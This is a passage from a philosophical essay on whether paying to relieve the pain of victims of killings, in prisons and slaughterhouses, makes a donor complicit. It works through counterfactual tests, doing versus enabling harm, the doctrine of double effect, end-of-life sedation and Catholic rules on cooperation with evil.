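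Franz and the donor both say that the killing would have happened anyway, but Franz says it to excuse a killing he carried out. The donor has not carried out a killing, so the remaining charge is that she helped with one. The fact that it would have happened in just the same way without her is good evidence that she did not help.

But it is only evidence if it is true. Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) summarise a paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who accepts the replacement argument when an act makes no difference but thinks people are too quick to claim that it makes none. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, but each bandit has taken a hundred beans, as many as one person had to eat. Glover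 concludes that when many acts add up to a harm, we should count a share of the harm against each act, even if nobody could detect its effect alone.

A bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans behind, so this agrees with the counterfactual test. If a thousand donors each make killing imperceptibly cheaper, and a hundred more victims die as a result, each donor has added a tenth of a killing on average.

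Other harms have a sharp threshold. Suppose a slaughterhouse will add a shift and kill 10,000 more birds once its savings reach a certain sum. Most gifts will change nothing, but one will trigger the extra shift. A donor with a one in a thousand chance of giving that gift adds ten deaths on average. Parfit makes the same point about voting. The chance of deciding an American presidential election may be one in a hundred million, but the result affects two hundred million people (his figure for the population), so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate can easily exceed the trouble of voting.

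Under the replacement argument, a donor can also lose credit for the good her money does. If another charity would have bought the same anaesthetic, her payment made no difference to how much pain was felt. Parfit imagines someone who can save either J's life or K's arm, and who knows that somebody else will certainly save J if he does not. This person should save K's arm. A donor has the same reason to look for a victim whom nobody else will help if someone else would pay in her place.

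### Doing, allowing and enabling

Many philosophers hold that doing harm, such as pushing a swimmer's head under water, is harder to justify than allowing harm, such as failing to throw a lifebelt when one could. Philippa Foot distinguished the two by the person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. On her account, a person does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it or by failing to stop it. She used "enabling" only for removing an obstacle, which is narrower than Mellema's use of the word.

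In the basic case, one sequence of events leads to the victim's death and another leads to the pain. The donor neither starts the sequence leading to the death nor keeps it going. She does not allow the death either, because people can only allow what they could have prevented. She interrupts the sequence leading to the pain, and she would have allowed the pain if she had kept her money.

Enabling becomes relevant if the anaesthetic stops a victim who might have fought free. The drug then removes an obstacle to the killing, and philosophers disagree about how serious that is. In one of Jeff McMahan's cases, a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the person's enemy pulls it away. In another, an accountant misunderstands his client and is about to give a tenth of the client's income to save people in a distant village, but the client telephones to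 stop the payment. The first looks like killing and the second like letting die, though both the enemy and the client removed something that would have saved lives. McMahan thinks it matters who supplied the protection, whether it was already working and whether it needed anything more from the person who withdrew it.

Fiona Woollard adds that removing a barrier can count as doing harm if the barrier belongs to the victim. A person's own strength is a very clear example. On her account, people who drug a victim who would otherwise have escaped may do harm themselves, which is worse than making the killer's work a little easier. If the obstacle was the killer's own distress at the screams, it did not belong to the victim, and removing it looks more like enabling harm.

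Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland distinguish enabling a harm from both doing and allowing it. They think people should give up more to avoid enabling a harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. Ordinary judgement seems to support their view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland found in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* that people treat removing a barrier as distinct from both doing and allowing harm.

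Enabling a harm is not always less serious than doing it. Someone who pulls the lever on a gallows only removes the trapdoor holding the condemned man up, but still kills him. Samuel Rickless explains that this is killing because nothing was threatening the man until the lever moved. The donor's victim already faces a killer, so on Rickless's explanation the donor's enabling is still less serious than killing, though Woollard would still ask whose barrier the drug removed.

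### Another person's choice

The killer's own decision also stands between the donor's payment and the death. Another person's decision plays a similar role in Williams's story of Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty local people. Their captain offers to release nineteen if Jim will shoot one. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot them all. Consequentialists treat the twenty deaths as a result of Jim's refusal like any other. Williams agrees that Jim may bear some responsibility for the deaths, but denies that Jim makes them happen, because Jim doesn't make Pedro shoot and Pedro acts on plans of his own.

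If this is right, a donor whose gift leaves a prison with spare money does not make the prison spend it on another execution. But the prison's choice can be free and still predictable. If its published policy is to spend every saving on more executions, the donor knows what her gift will do, and it would be evasive to call the result entirely the prison's responsibility. The prison bears most of the blame because it chose how to spend the money, but whether she should have paid is still an open question.

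In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) gives the other person's choice a different role, holding that principals and accomplices both make a causal difference and that accomplices make theirs through what principals do. He rejects the idea, which he finds in a remark by Solzhenitsyn, that a wrong could come into the world "through" someone who made no difference to it. So on his account, a donor who has no effect on the killing is not an accomplice to it.

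But Gardner also thinks that preventing wrongs is everyone's concern, whoever commits them, and that failing to prevent one can make a person an accomplice. He says it often doesn't, partly because preventing other people's wrongs tends to demand more of us and achieve less than avoiding our own. In the basic case, however, preventing the pain is cheap and certain to work. His view therefore suggests that a bystander who refuses to pay may be an accomplice to the infliction of pain, so the donor may not avoid complicity by keeping her money.

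### Three versions of the basic case

In the original case the anaesthetic is separable, meaning that someone can give it without the killing and it is no part of how the killer kills. We can test this by asking what would happen if the killer changed his mind at the last moment. The victim would wake up an hour later, alive, and the donor would still have got everything she paid for.

Now suppose the killer has a machine that kills slowly, and the donor buys him a new one that knocks out and then kills the victim in a single operation. Nobody can use it to relieve pain without also killing. Her money has bought the machine that causes the death. By the counterfactual test she has still harmed nobody, since the old machine would have killed the same victim at the same time.

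Lepora and Goodin's measure of centrality gives a similar answer if the old machine was reliable. According to the reading notes *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, they list the ways the wrong could happen, weight each by its probability, and calculate the proportion in which the contribution is necessary. That proportion is zero if the old machine never fails, and 5 per cent if it fails one time in twenty and the victim then goes free.

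However, the donor can no longer say that she had nothing to do with how the killer killed. Just as Franz could not excuse himself by pointing to Hans, she cannot excuse herself for supplying a killing machine by pointing to the old one in the shed. She needs a justification, and she has one, because the machine spares each victim great pain. Stunning equipment built into a slaughter line, or a sedative that is part of an execution procedure, may be closer to this version than to the separable anaesthetic.

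In a third version the anaesthetic is separable, but the gift changes what the principal can afford. Say a prison carries out 100 executions a year at $1,000 each. It had planned to buy anaesthetic, at $50 a dose, for 40 of the prisoners and none for the other 60. A donor gives $5,000, enough for all 100. The prison saves the $2,000 it had set aside and spends it on two more executions, without anaesthetic. Her receipt shows 100 doses, but the effect of her gift was that 60 people died without pain instead of in pain, and two people died who would otherwise have lived.

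Restricting the gift to anaesthetic would not help, because the prison would still save the $2,000. The donor would do better to pay only for the 60 doses that the prison would not have bought otherwise. The number of killings can also rise for reasons unrelated to money, for instance if painless executions meet less public resistance.

### How many extra killings would cancel the benefit

Suppose we can measure harms on a single scale. Each death costs D, apart from any pain, and the pain of each killing costs S. The intervention removes a share e of that pain. If it also raises the number of killings by a fraction g, then N killings become N(1 + g), and the total harm changes as follows:

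before: N(D + S)

after: N(1 + g)(D + (1 − e)S)

Total harm falls only if the second figure is smaller than the first. Cancelling N and rearranging gives the break-even point:

g < eS / (D + (1 − e)S)

The fraction is the harm that the intervention removes from each killing, divided by the harm that each extra killing adds.

In the table, S is 5 and the intervention removes 80 per cent of the pain, so e is 0.8. There are 1,000 killings to begin with.

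| Harm of each death (D) | Total harm before | Total after, if killings do not rise | Harm added by each extra killing | Extra killings that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 4,000 (400%) |
| 10 | 15,000 | 11,000 | 11 | About 364 (36%) |
| 100 | 105,000 | 101,000 | 101 | About 40 (4%) |

The benefit is the same in every row, but it offsets far fewer extra deaths as death becomes worse relative to pain. Two donors who agree about every fact could therefore disagree about the payment. Someone who thinks that death does a chicken very little harm can accept a large increase in killings, while someone who thinks that death is the main wrong done to a prisoner can accept almost none. The donors don't need to agree on units, because only the ratio of D to S matters.

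The prison needs a separate calculation because it would have anaesthetised some of the victims anyway. The donor removed 4 units of pain from each of 60 people, or 240 in all. The two extra executions add 30 units of harm if D is 10 and 210 if D is 100. The gift therefore reduces total harm in both cases, though only slightly in the second, and increases it if D is above 115.

Donors will rarely know g, but they can use the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that killings will not change and a one in ten chance that they will rise by half. The expected rise is 5 per cent. That is well within the limit if D is 10 but too much if D is 100, even though the payment will most likely relieve pain without adding any killings. If humane methods bring abolition closer, g is negative, and the payment does more good than the pain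 relief alone.

Someone may have a complaint even when the total harm falls. If killings rise from 1,000 to 1,100 and D is 10, the original victims gain 4,000 units and the hundred extra victims lose 1,100. The lower total does not give any of the hundred a reason to accept his own death. The complaint is weaker if everyone faced the same risk of execution from the start, since each person's expected harm then falls whenever the total does. But extra victims often come from a particular group, such as people convicted of lesser crimes, whom the prison would have spared if executions were harder to carry out.

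The sum must change again for animals bred for slaughter. An extra pig killed is usually an extra pig born, so it has not lost a future it would otherwise have had. For each extra animal, we should replace D + (1 − e)S with H, the overall badness of its life, including its death. The limit is then eS/H. If life on the farm is so bad that H is 40, killings can rise by up to 10 per cent before the benefit disappears. If the animal's life is good on balance, H is negative and extra animals make the total better, at least if a good life counts as a benefit to the animal that gets it. That assumption is controversial. McMahan (2025) discusses Peter Singer's arguments both for and against the view that animals are replaceable, meaning that a new animal can make up for the loss of one that was killed.

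### European money for drug enforcement

In 2010 the International Harm Reduction Association, a campaigning organisation, accused European governments of funding activities that led to more death sentences. Its report, *Complicity or Abolition* (Lines, Barrett and Gallahue, 2010), counted 32 jurisdictions whose laws allowed the death penalty for drug offences. European governments and the European Commission were paying for drug enforcement in several of them, largely through the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The association argued that training and equipment lead to more arrests and convictions, and that where drug offences carry the death penalty, more convictions are likely to mean more death sentences and perhaps more executions.

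The evidence linking donors' money to particular deaths varied. One programme set up border offices so that police in six Asian countries could work together. In 2005 this cooperation led to the arrest of a trafficker, Han Yongwan, in Laos. Laos sent him to China, which executed him in 2008. Britain had contributed 24 per cent of the programme's $26 million and the European Commission 3 per cent. Another trafficker, Tan Xiaolin, also died after a joint operation, but Japan had paid for that project. In Iran the link was weaker. Four European countries funded a UNODC project that opened a border office in Zahedan, where the association counted 24 hangings for drug offences between 2007 and 2009. Lines and colleagues presented the hangings as an illustration of the risk, whether or not the project had led to the arrests.

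Even Han's case does not fully meet the counterfactual test, because the four countries working together to catch him might have done so without European money. Britain's 24 per cent contribution also did not make it responsible for 24 per cent of his execution. The general charge is harder to answer, because UNODC itself had listed an increase in successful prosecutions as a measure of success for its programme in the region. Either the money achieved its purpose and more people faced a possible death sentence, or the donors wasted it. Police, judges and executioners all made their own choices, but some of these countries had mandatory death sentences for certain drug crimes, which made the judges' decisions easy to predict.

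The European donors did not want anyone executed, just as the donor in the basic case does not want the victim to die. But unlike that donor's money, drug enforcement money does nothing to make executions less painful, so e is zero, and so is the break-even point. Any rise in executions therefore increases total harm, unless the drug crime that the projects prevented outweighs it.

Lines and colleagues also borrowed a test of complicity that the UN human rights office had written for companies. A company is complicit if it knowingly gives practical help that has a substantial effect on an abuse, to the degree that without it the abuse would probably not have happened "to the same extent or in the same way". The words "to the same extent" fit the charge against the drug enforcement donors. But "in the same way", taken literally, would make the donor in the basic case complicit, because without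 her the victim would have died differently, in agony. A test of complicity needs to distinguish help that makes an abuse worse from help that makes it less bad.

Lines and colleagues proposed withholding the money until a country had abolished the death penalty for drug offences, or had at least stopped executing people. Withholding enforcement money does not hurt the people at risk of execution, and might protect them. But a donor who withheld an anaesthetic on the same terms would leave every victim in pain until the killings stopped.

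## The doctrine of double effect applied to the donor

A donor whose gift leads a prison to carry out two more executions can say that she never meant that to happen. The doctrine of double effect is the best-known account of when such a reply is good enough. In the basic case, the donor foresees the victim's death but does not intend it, and some people use the doctrine to defend her there too. She doesn't need that defense, and it can make her position look worse than it is.

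### Aquinas and the four conditions

The doctrine began with a question about self-defence. Augustine had held that a private citizen may not kill even to save his own life. Thomas Aquinas disagreed in the thirteenth century, in the *Summa Theologica* article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* He pointed out that one act can have two effects, and that the person may intend only one of them. Someone who fights off an attacker may save his life and also kill the attacker. If he intends only to save his life, he does nothing unlawful, provided he uses no more force than he needs. Aquinas allowed soldiers and officers of the law, but not private citizens, to intend to kill for the public good.

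Later writers turned this into a list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. In outline, a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
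3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine with two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to demoralize the enemy. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the explosion will kill the same number of civilians nearby. The terror bomber fails the second and third conditions, because he intends the deaths as his means of demoralizing the enemy. The tactical bomber meets them, because his raid would still succeed if every civilian survived.

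The tactical bomber must still meet the fourth condition, proportionality. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Bioethics in Brief* compares two drugs that each kill a very small number of people through allergic reactions. A company might be justified in selling the one that saves many lives, but not the one that treats acne. Michael Walzer adds that people who cause harm as a side effect must try to reduce it, even if that means running more risk themselves or giving up some of the benefit.

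### Taking the donor through the conditions

*Intending to avoid the treatment burdens only* (Arima, 2025) describes the doctrine as covering acts with at least one good and one bad foreseeable consequence. In the basic case, the payment spares the victim pain, which is a good consequence. The donor also foresees the victim's death, but the death is not a consequence of the payment, because it would have come at the same hour anyway. The payment therefore has no bad consequence for the doctrine to excuse.

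Whether the death is an effect of the donor's payment matters because, if it is, she might not meet the fourth condition. She would need a reason serious enough to justify causing the death, and sparing someone an hour of pain usually isn't one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she intends only to relieve the pain. So anyone who defends the donor by calling the death a "side effect" of her gift concedes that she helped cause it, and may then be unable to justify the gift.

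The doctrine becomes relevant when the gift itself has bad effects, such as causing extra killings or prolonging a practice. Suppose the donor in the earlier prison example had foreseen that the prison would spend the $2,000 it saved on two more executions.

A donor who pays for pain relief meets the first condition because her act is good. But a donor who buys the principal a machine that knocks out and kills the victim in one operation may not meet it. Anyone who thinks it wrong in itself to supply the means of an unjust killing will reject that gift, however much pain the machine prevents.

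She meets the second condition if she does not aim at the extra executions. One sign of this is that she would be just as happy if the prison returned the $2,000 to the taxpayer. The shareholder who pays for anaesthetic to make customers feel less troubled does not meet the condition, because the shareholder wants the killing to continue.

How a donor feels about the extra executions is poor evidence of what she intends. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre gives the example of doctors who stop a treatment because it no longer helps enough to justify its burdens. They may be glad that the patient's death will free a bed without having intended to free it. A person can also kill with great reluctance and still intend to kill. The centre recommends checking whether one would have made the same decision without the welcome side effect.

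A donor who buys anaesthetic easily meets the third condition, because the drug prevents pain without killing anyone, but the condition is much harder to meet for a donor who buys a faster method of killing. Arima discusses a woman who refuses a blood transfusion after a car accident because she would need a wheelchair if she lived. Even if she says she only wants to avoid the wheelchair, her death is her means, because she can avoid the wheelchair only by dying. Similarly, a sharper axe shortens the victim's pain only by killing him sooner. If nobody may ever intend an innocent person's death, the donor may not buy the axe, even for someone who will otherwise die slowly within the hour. Many people will think this too strict and prefer versions of the doctrine that make intentional harm harder to justify but don't always forbid it.

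For the fourth condition, the donor can start by calculating how many extra killings would cancel the benefit. But the doctrine also requires her to look for less harmful ways of achieving the same good. She could have paid only for the doses that the prison was not going to buy, which would have left it no savings to spend. If she knew this and could have arranged it, the larger gift was wrong even if it reduced total harm.

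Some versions of the doctrine would not cover the donor. The physician and ethicist Daniel Sulmasy sets nine conditions, which Lee (2026) lists in *The last low whispers revisited*. One is that the effects must flow immediately from the act and not through other agents. The extra executions depend on the prison's decisions, and even the pain relief depends on whoever gives the injection, so someone who only pays could never meet this condition. Her case would instead fall under the separate rules on formal and material cooperation. Watt, in *Double Effect Reasoning*, applies the distinction between intending and foreseeing to other people's wrongdoing as well. A doctor who refuses to assist a suicide may foresee that a colleague will do so, but Watt thinks the doctor should not help the patient find that colleague.

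Even if the doctrine permits her gift, the donor may still have to answer for its side effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a common misinterpretation the view that showing a commander did not intend civilian deaths is enough to show he was not responsible for them. In *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, Roughley separates the claim that a side effect is easier to justify from the claim that it is less attributable to the person who caused it. The donor needs only the first claim. She can accept that the two executions are partly her doing, and explain why she made the gift and what she did to prevent them.

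### Palliative sedation

Doctors who treat the dying seem to need the doctrine more than the donor does, because a drug that relieves suffering might also shorten the patient's life. The donor would be in a similar position if the anaesthetic could stop the victim's breathing before the killer arrived.

The danger is smaller than many people think. Specialists have repeatedly found that opioids rarely suppress breathing when doctors use them properly. In *General anaesthesia in end‐of‐life care*, Takla, Savulescu and colleagues (2021) report no statistically significant difference in average survival between dying patients who receive continuous deep sedation and those who do not. In one Swedish unit, doctors gave 22 patients slow infusions of the anaesthetic propofol for between one and 14 days. In surgery, doctors usually give a large dose quickly, which can kill a patient who gets no help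 with breathing.

Much of the recent argument is therefore about consciousness. Just under a fifth of people who die of cancer in Japan receive some form of sedation, according to a survey that Arima (2026) cites in *Considering the ethics of sedation*. Sedation can take away their last chance to talk to their families. Sulmasy holds that losing consciousness is always a harm, and that doctors may intentionally suppress consciousness until death only when symptoms are so severe that they have taken over the patient's mind. He allows them to give drugs that calm overexcited nerve cells and to accept drowsiness as a side effect.

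Whether doctors can use this defence depends on what they intend. Midazolam controls seizures and also makes patients drowsy. A doctor who gives it to a dying patient with seizures may say that the drowsiness is a side effect. In *Double-effect sedation* (2025), Arima argues that this is sometimes true but very often false, because doctors frequently want the patient less conscious as well. One way to tell is whether the doctor would raise the dose if the seizures stopped but the patient remained wide awake and distressed. If she would, she was also aiming at lowered consciousness. Arima concludes that the doctrine may not justify sedation in such cases. He accepts that this may disappoint supporters of current practice, but thinks that anyone who wants to prohibit euthanasia absolutely must apply the same principle to sedation.

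Arima's argument matters here because a donor who pays for a general anaesthetic intends the victim's unconsciousness as the means of preventing pain, so she cannot call it a side effect. If Sulmasy is right that permanent unconsciousness is a harm that people must not intend, her act may be wrong under the doctrine even in the basic case. Her fault would be taking away the victim's last conscious hour, not contributing to the death.

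Takla, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020) reply in *A conscious choice* that the value of consciousness depends on what it contains, and that near death the bad can outweigh the good. Lee gives an example even closer to the donor's case. Sulmasy accepts anaesthesia for surgery because it helps to restore the patient's health. But some patients die during surgery, and their families do not regret the anaesthetic for taking away some final moments of awareness. It helped the patient at the time by preventing agony. Lee also compares sedation with amputation, in which a surgeon intentionally causes serious harm because the same patient benefits overall.

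Lee's argument seems right, and it applies directly to someone who would otherwise be awake while a killer hurt him. But it depends on the victim's wishes. Sigmund Freud, dying of cancer, refused sedation because he wanted to think clearly. A human victim might want the last hour for prayer or goodbyes, so someone should ask him before giving the drug.

### Acting because the victim will die

The donor in the basic case would not buy the anaesthetic if the killer were not about to kill. The killing is therefore one of her reasons for acting, but that does not mean she intends it. People often act because of facts they deplore, as when firefighters buy hoses because houses catch fire. To intend the killing, the donor would have to act in order to bring it about, and she does not.

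To the categories of intended and merely foreseen effects, the philosopher Frances Kamm adds a third, in which a person acts because of an effect the act will have, but not in order to produce it. Suppose you want to give a party to have fun, but the mess would spoil it. You then realise that your friends will feel indebted to you and will help to clean up. You give the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Kamm calls her view the doctrine of triple effect.

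Kamm uses the distinction to explain a puzzle from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. You can turn it onto a side track where one person stands, but that track loops back, so the trolley would still kill the five if it did not hit the one. Many people think you may turn it, although hitting the one seems to be a means of saving the five. On Kamm's account, you turn the trolley because it will hit him, but not in order to hit him. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect*, doubts that this difference matters morally.

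Lee gives a medical example in *Against the intention-based objection to euthanasia*. Mr Gray is near death and in severe distress. If Dr Clemens sedates him at 5:00, the drug will relieve his distress and cause his death by 5:20. The hospital director is fanatically opposed to sedation and will torture Mr Gray if Dr Clemens sedates him and he is still alive at 5:30. If she does not sedate him, the director will do nothing. Dr Clemens sedates him in order to relieve his distress, and because he will die before the director can torture him. She cannot be sedating him in order to save him from torture, since he would face no torture if she left him alone.

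Lee thinks that the doctor acts permissibly, and that this weakens one objection to euthanasia. If the prospect of causing a death may properly guide a doctor, it is hard to see why aiming at the death would be worse. An opponent of euthanasia could reject that last step. Defending the donor in the basic case requires neither that step nor Kamm's third category, because the donor does not cause the death she relies on.

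Other donors might need Kamm's distinction. Suppose a charity offers stunning equipment to a slaughterhouse that would normally switch it off after a month to save on maintenance. Stunned animals are easier to handle, so the line will run faster and kill more animals, and the extra income will pay for the upkeep. The charity's staff go ahead because the line will speed up, but their aim is to prevent pain. On Kamm's distinction, they do not intend the extra killings. If they helped the manager plan a faster line so that the equipment would stay on, they would be much closer to intending them.

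The example of Dr Clemens does not show that the charity's gift is permissible. Lee explains that Dr Clemens may act because an early death benefits Mr Gray by saving him from torture. The extra animals killed on the faster line get no comparable benefit from their deaths. The charity would still have to show that the pain it prevents justifies the extra killings.

### Stunning without intending slaughter

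*Plans and their Accomplishment* recounts the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's argument that a terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead, so he can say that their actual deaths are a regrettable side effect. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse, but it is difficult to say exactly what is wrong with it. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the means a person chooses that it seems evasive to deny intending them, and no agreed test separates these harms from real side effects.

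A charity that pays to have animals stunned for slaughter may say that it does not intend the slaughter. Critics could accuse it of the same evasion as the bomber, but the two claims are quite different if the stunning is separable from the slaughter. The bomber needs something that, in practice, only the civilians' deaths will give him, whereas the charity would achieve its aim even if the slaughterman walked out and the animals woke up unharmed.

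A stunner whose current also stops the heart is a harder case. The charity could say that it intends only to make the animal unconscious, and this may be true if it would have been equally happy with a current that didn't stop the heart. But if it chose the stronger current because stopping the heart guarantees that the animal cannot wake, then it also intends to stop the heart.

*What have I done?* proposes settling such questions by our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. By that test, people who pay for separable stunning are paying to have animals stunned, while those who buy a combined machine are buying slaughter equipment. This fits common sense but will not persuade a critic who thinks common sense is too forgiving about slaughter.

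Warren Quinn offered a different solution that doesn't depend on whether the harm itself is intended. He asked whether someone deliberately involves the victims in something to serve his own purpose, and whether harm comes to them partly because of that involvement. The terror bomber involves the civilians in this way even if he only wants them to look dead. Quinn called this direct agency and thought it needed a stronger justification than indirect agency, though he didn't think it was always wrong.

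His test seems to make the donor a direct agent of harm when the anaesthetic also stops the victim from struggling, because she deliberately makes the victim unconscious and this helps the killer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty about risky surgery. The surgeon deliberately exposes the patient to danger, and if the patient dies, the harm comes from what the surgeon intended. Yet the operation may be justified because it was the patient's best chance. The donor can likewise argue that she acted for the victim's benefit, though that argument is weaker if the victim might otherwise have escaped.

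Watt thinks we can condemn some acts without deciding whether the person intended the harm. A surgeon who removes vital organs from a living patient might not intend the death, since the organs would be just as useful if the patient somehow survived. But he intends to invade the patient's body, foreseeing that this will do the patient only serious harm, and Watt thinks that is enough to make the operation wrong, however many lives it saves. Giving an anaesthetic also invades the body, but it benefits the victim, so this prohibition does not apply to the donor who pays for it.

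Critics' judgements about what a donor intends may also be unreliable. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of the result. Someone who hates slaughter may therefore conclude too quickly that a charity intends the extra killings its equipment makes possible. The charity's supporters may make the opposite mistake.

### Whether intention affects what is permissible

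So far we have assumed that a person's intentions can make an act wrong. According to McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), most moral philosophers accepted this until about forty years earlier. Thomson was among those who rejected it. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon describes her example of a dying patient in great pain. The only drug that will relieve the pain will also kill him, and he wants to take it. Thomson thinks it absurd that the doctor's intention should decide whether the doctor may give it to him. If the doctor dislikes him and relishes his death, that is a serious fault in the doctor, but the patient should not have to wait for a kinder one.

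Scanlon adds an example from war. A commander asks the prime minister whether he may bomb a munitions plant. The bombing would kill civilians nearby and probably weaken public support for the war. It would be odd for the prime minister to reply that the answer depends on whether the commander would intend the civilians to die. She would want to know how much the plant matters and how many people the raid would kill.

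Scanlon still has to explain why double effect seems so convincing. He imagines a patient who will die without a certain drug. It seems permissible to give the drug to five other patients who need it to survive, but not to withhold it so that five people can have his organs when he dies. Believers in the doctrine say the difference is whether the doctor intends the patient's death. Scanlon says that the five patients' need for the drug justifies an exception to the duty to treat him, and that other people's need for his organs does not. On his view, moral principles mainly guide people who are deciding what to do. We can also use them afterwards to criticise how someone decided, and it is easy to confuse the two uses. Lillehammer's *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* traces Scanlon's later case against the doctrine to the same confusion between two questions.

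According to Moschella, Uwe Steinhoff objects that the standard pairs of cases differ in more than intention. For example, one of the two bombers destroys a military target and the other does not. When the cases differ only in intention, Steinhoff sees no difference in what is permissible.

Joshua Stuchlik has a good answer to the prime minister example, which, as Giebel (2016) explains, distinguishes whether an act is permissible from whether a particular person does it well. On his view, an act is permissible if someone with reasonable beliefs about the circumstances could do it well, and doing it well requires a good intention. The prime minister doesn't need to ask about this commander's motives, only whether a decent commander could order the raid. A decent commander could order the raid on the plant, but not a raid whose only point is to terrify civilians.

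This answer preserves a role for intention but agrees with Thomson that the malicious doctor in her example may give the drug, because a kind doctor would be permitted to. The same reasoning applies to the shareholder's payment.

Watt defends a stronger role for intention. Most people agree that ultimate aims matter, and she sees no reason why the more immediate intentions that serve them should matter less. Someone who kills an innocent person to benefit humanity still commits murder. She also argues that our choices form our character, so a doctor who aims at a patient's death damages herself as well as the patient.

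Thomson agrees that bad intentions reflect badly on a person, so she could accept most of what Watt says about character. Watt's example of murder does not settle the dispute either, since Scanlon can say that benefiting humanity does not justify an exception to the rule against killing. But intentions matter in practice, in a way the critics' examples tend to hide. A terror bomber whose targets take shelter will look for other civilians, while a tactical bomber will go home once he has destroyed the factory. If customers stopped caring about pain, the shareholder would stop buying anaesthetic, but the compassionate donor would keep buying it. Anyone who relies on a donor for years therefore has good reason to ask what she is trying to achieve. Scanlon can agree, since the donor's aims are evidence of what she will do next.

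### The donor's defence without the doctrine

If Thomson and Scanlon are right, the donor's defence in the basic case is no weaker. Her defence is that she prevented the victim's pain and did not contribute to his death, and neither claim depends on what she intended.

Without the doctrine of double effect, the donor to the prison can no longer argue that two executions she merely foresaw are easier to justify than two she aimed at, so she has to justify her part in them in some other way. A consequentialist would approve of her gift if it reduced total harm even slightly. But someone would not approve of it if they thought that helping to cause deaths requires much more than a slight reduction in total harm, and her good intentions would no longer help her case.

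She could still argue that the prison chose to spend the money on executions, that she could not be sure it would, and that she had no better way of relieving the pain. Alison McIntyre and other critics of double effect think that considerations like these, not the doctrine, determine whether the donor's act is justified. In their view, the fourth condition is too vague to justify anything until someone specifies which reasons are serious enough, and the doctrine adds nothing after that.

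Her intentions would still affect how much blame she deserves and distinguish her from the shareholder. But they would not excuse her for choosing the larger gift if she knew a smaller one would have relieved the same pain.

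## When helping a wrongdoer is permissible

A donor whose gift leads a prison to carry out two more executions does harm only through what the prison decides to do. Catholic moralists have separate rules for such cases, which they call cooperation with evil. The US Supreme Court cited two Catholic theologians when it discussed these rules in 2014.

### The Catholic rules

The theologian Albino Barrera traces the distinction between formal and material cooperation to the eighteenth-century writer Alphonsus Liguori. Formal cooperation means joining in the wrongdoer's bad will, which Liguori held is always a sin. Material cooperation means joining only in the wrongdoer's action, and it is sometimes permissible. Someone who lends a burglar a ladder because she wants the house robbed cooperates formally. In an example from the briefing *Cooperation with Evil*, a bus driver who can foresee that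 some of his passengers are on their way to do harm cooperates materially. Nearly everyone who pays taxes also cooperates materially.

*Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality* (Oderberg, 2017) treats these rules as double effect applied to harm that someone else does. On this view, the wrongdoer's act counts as the bad side effect of helping, and the doctrine's four conditions apply to the helper.

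The first condition, that the act itself must be permissible, rules out immediate cooperation, which means carrying out the wrong jointly with the principal or performing part of it. A man who joins in a gang rape because the gang frightens him acts wrongly, however much he hates it. Mediate cooperation, which means supplying the means or the conditions for the wrong, can be permissible, because handing over keys or holding a ladder is not wrong in itself. The second condition rules out formal cooperation. The third requires that the good the helper hopes for come from her own act and not from the principal's wrong. In Oderberg's example, Tom gives Vincent money for a boat to traffic people in, because Vincent will pay him back double out of the proceeds. Tom fails the third condition even if he disapproves of trafficking, because he is using it to make money.

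Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth condition, proportion. The worse the wrong, and the more closely the helper's act implicates her in it, the stronger the reason she needs. Oderberg measures closeness in two ways. The first is how many significant steps separate the help from the wrong. Help is proximate if there are few and remote if there are many. Time and distance matter less than one might expect. A man who arranges a roadblock weeks ahead is a proximate cooperator if a terrorist needs nothing else from anyone to plant his bomb. The second measure is how dispensable the help is. It is worse to give a fraudster a password that nobody else knows than one he could easily have found elsewhere.

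Oderberg applies these measures to two Scottish midwives who believed that abortion was gravely wrong. They asked not to have to delegate to, supervise or support staff who provided abortions, and lost their case in the UK Supreme Court in 2014. Oderberg thinks a court that accepted the cooperation rules could have distinguished between the midwives' tasks. Arranging the night shift was remote cooperation, because the ward would need shifts even if it performed no abortions, and the fear of losing one's job could justify it. Booking in a patient was proximate cooperation, because it started the process for a particular abortion. He doubts that, given the midwives' beliefs, anything less than a threat to their own lives could have justified booking in the patient.

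### Paying for the wrong and paying for relief beside it

Suppose the killer in the basic case is too squeamish to do the killing himself and plans to hire a cheap, clumsy assassin. The donor could pay the extra fee for a skilled one, who would kill so fast that the victim hardly felt it. Her motive would be the same as if she had bought an anaesthetic, and the victim would suffer about as little. But her fee would pay for the killing, and the relief would come only from the killing itself, as with the sharper axe. The payment therefore fails Oderberg's third condition, as Tom's did, while buying an anaesthetic does not.

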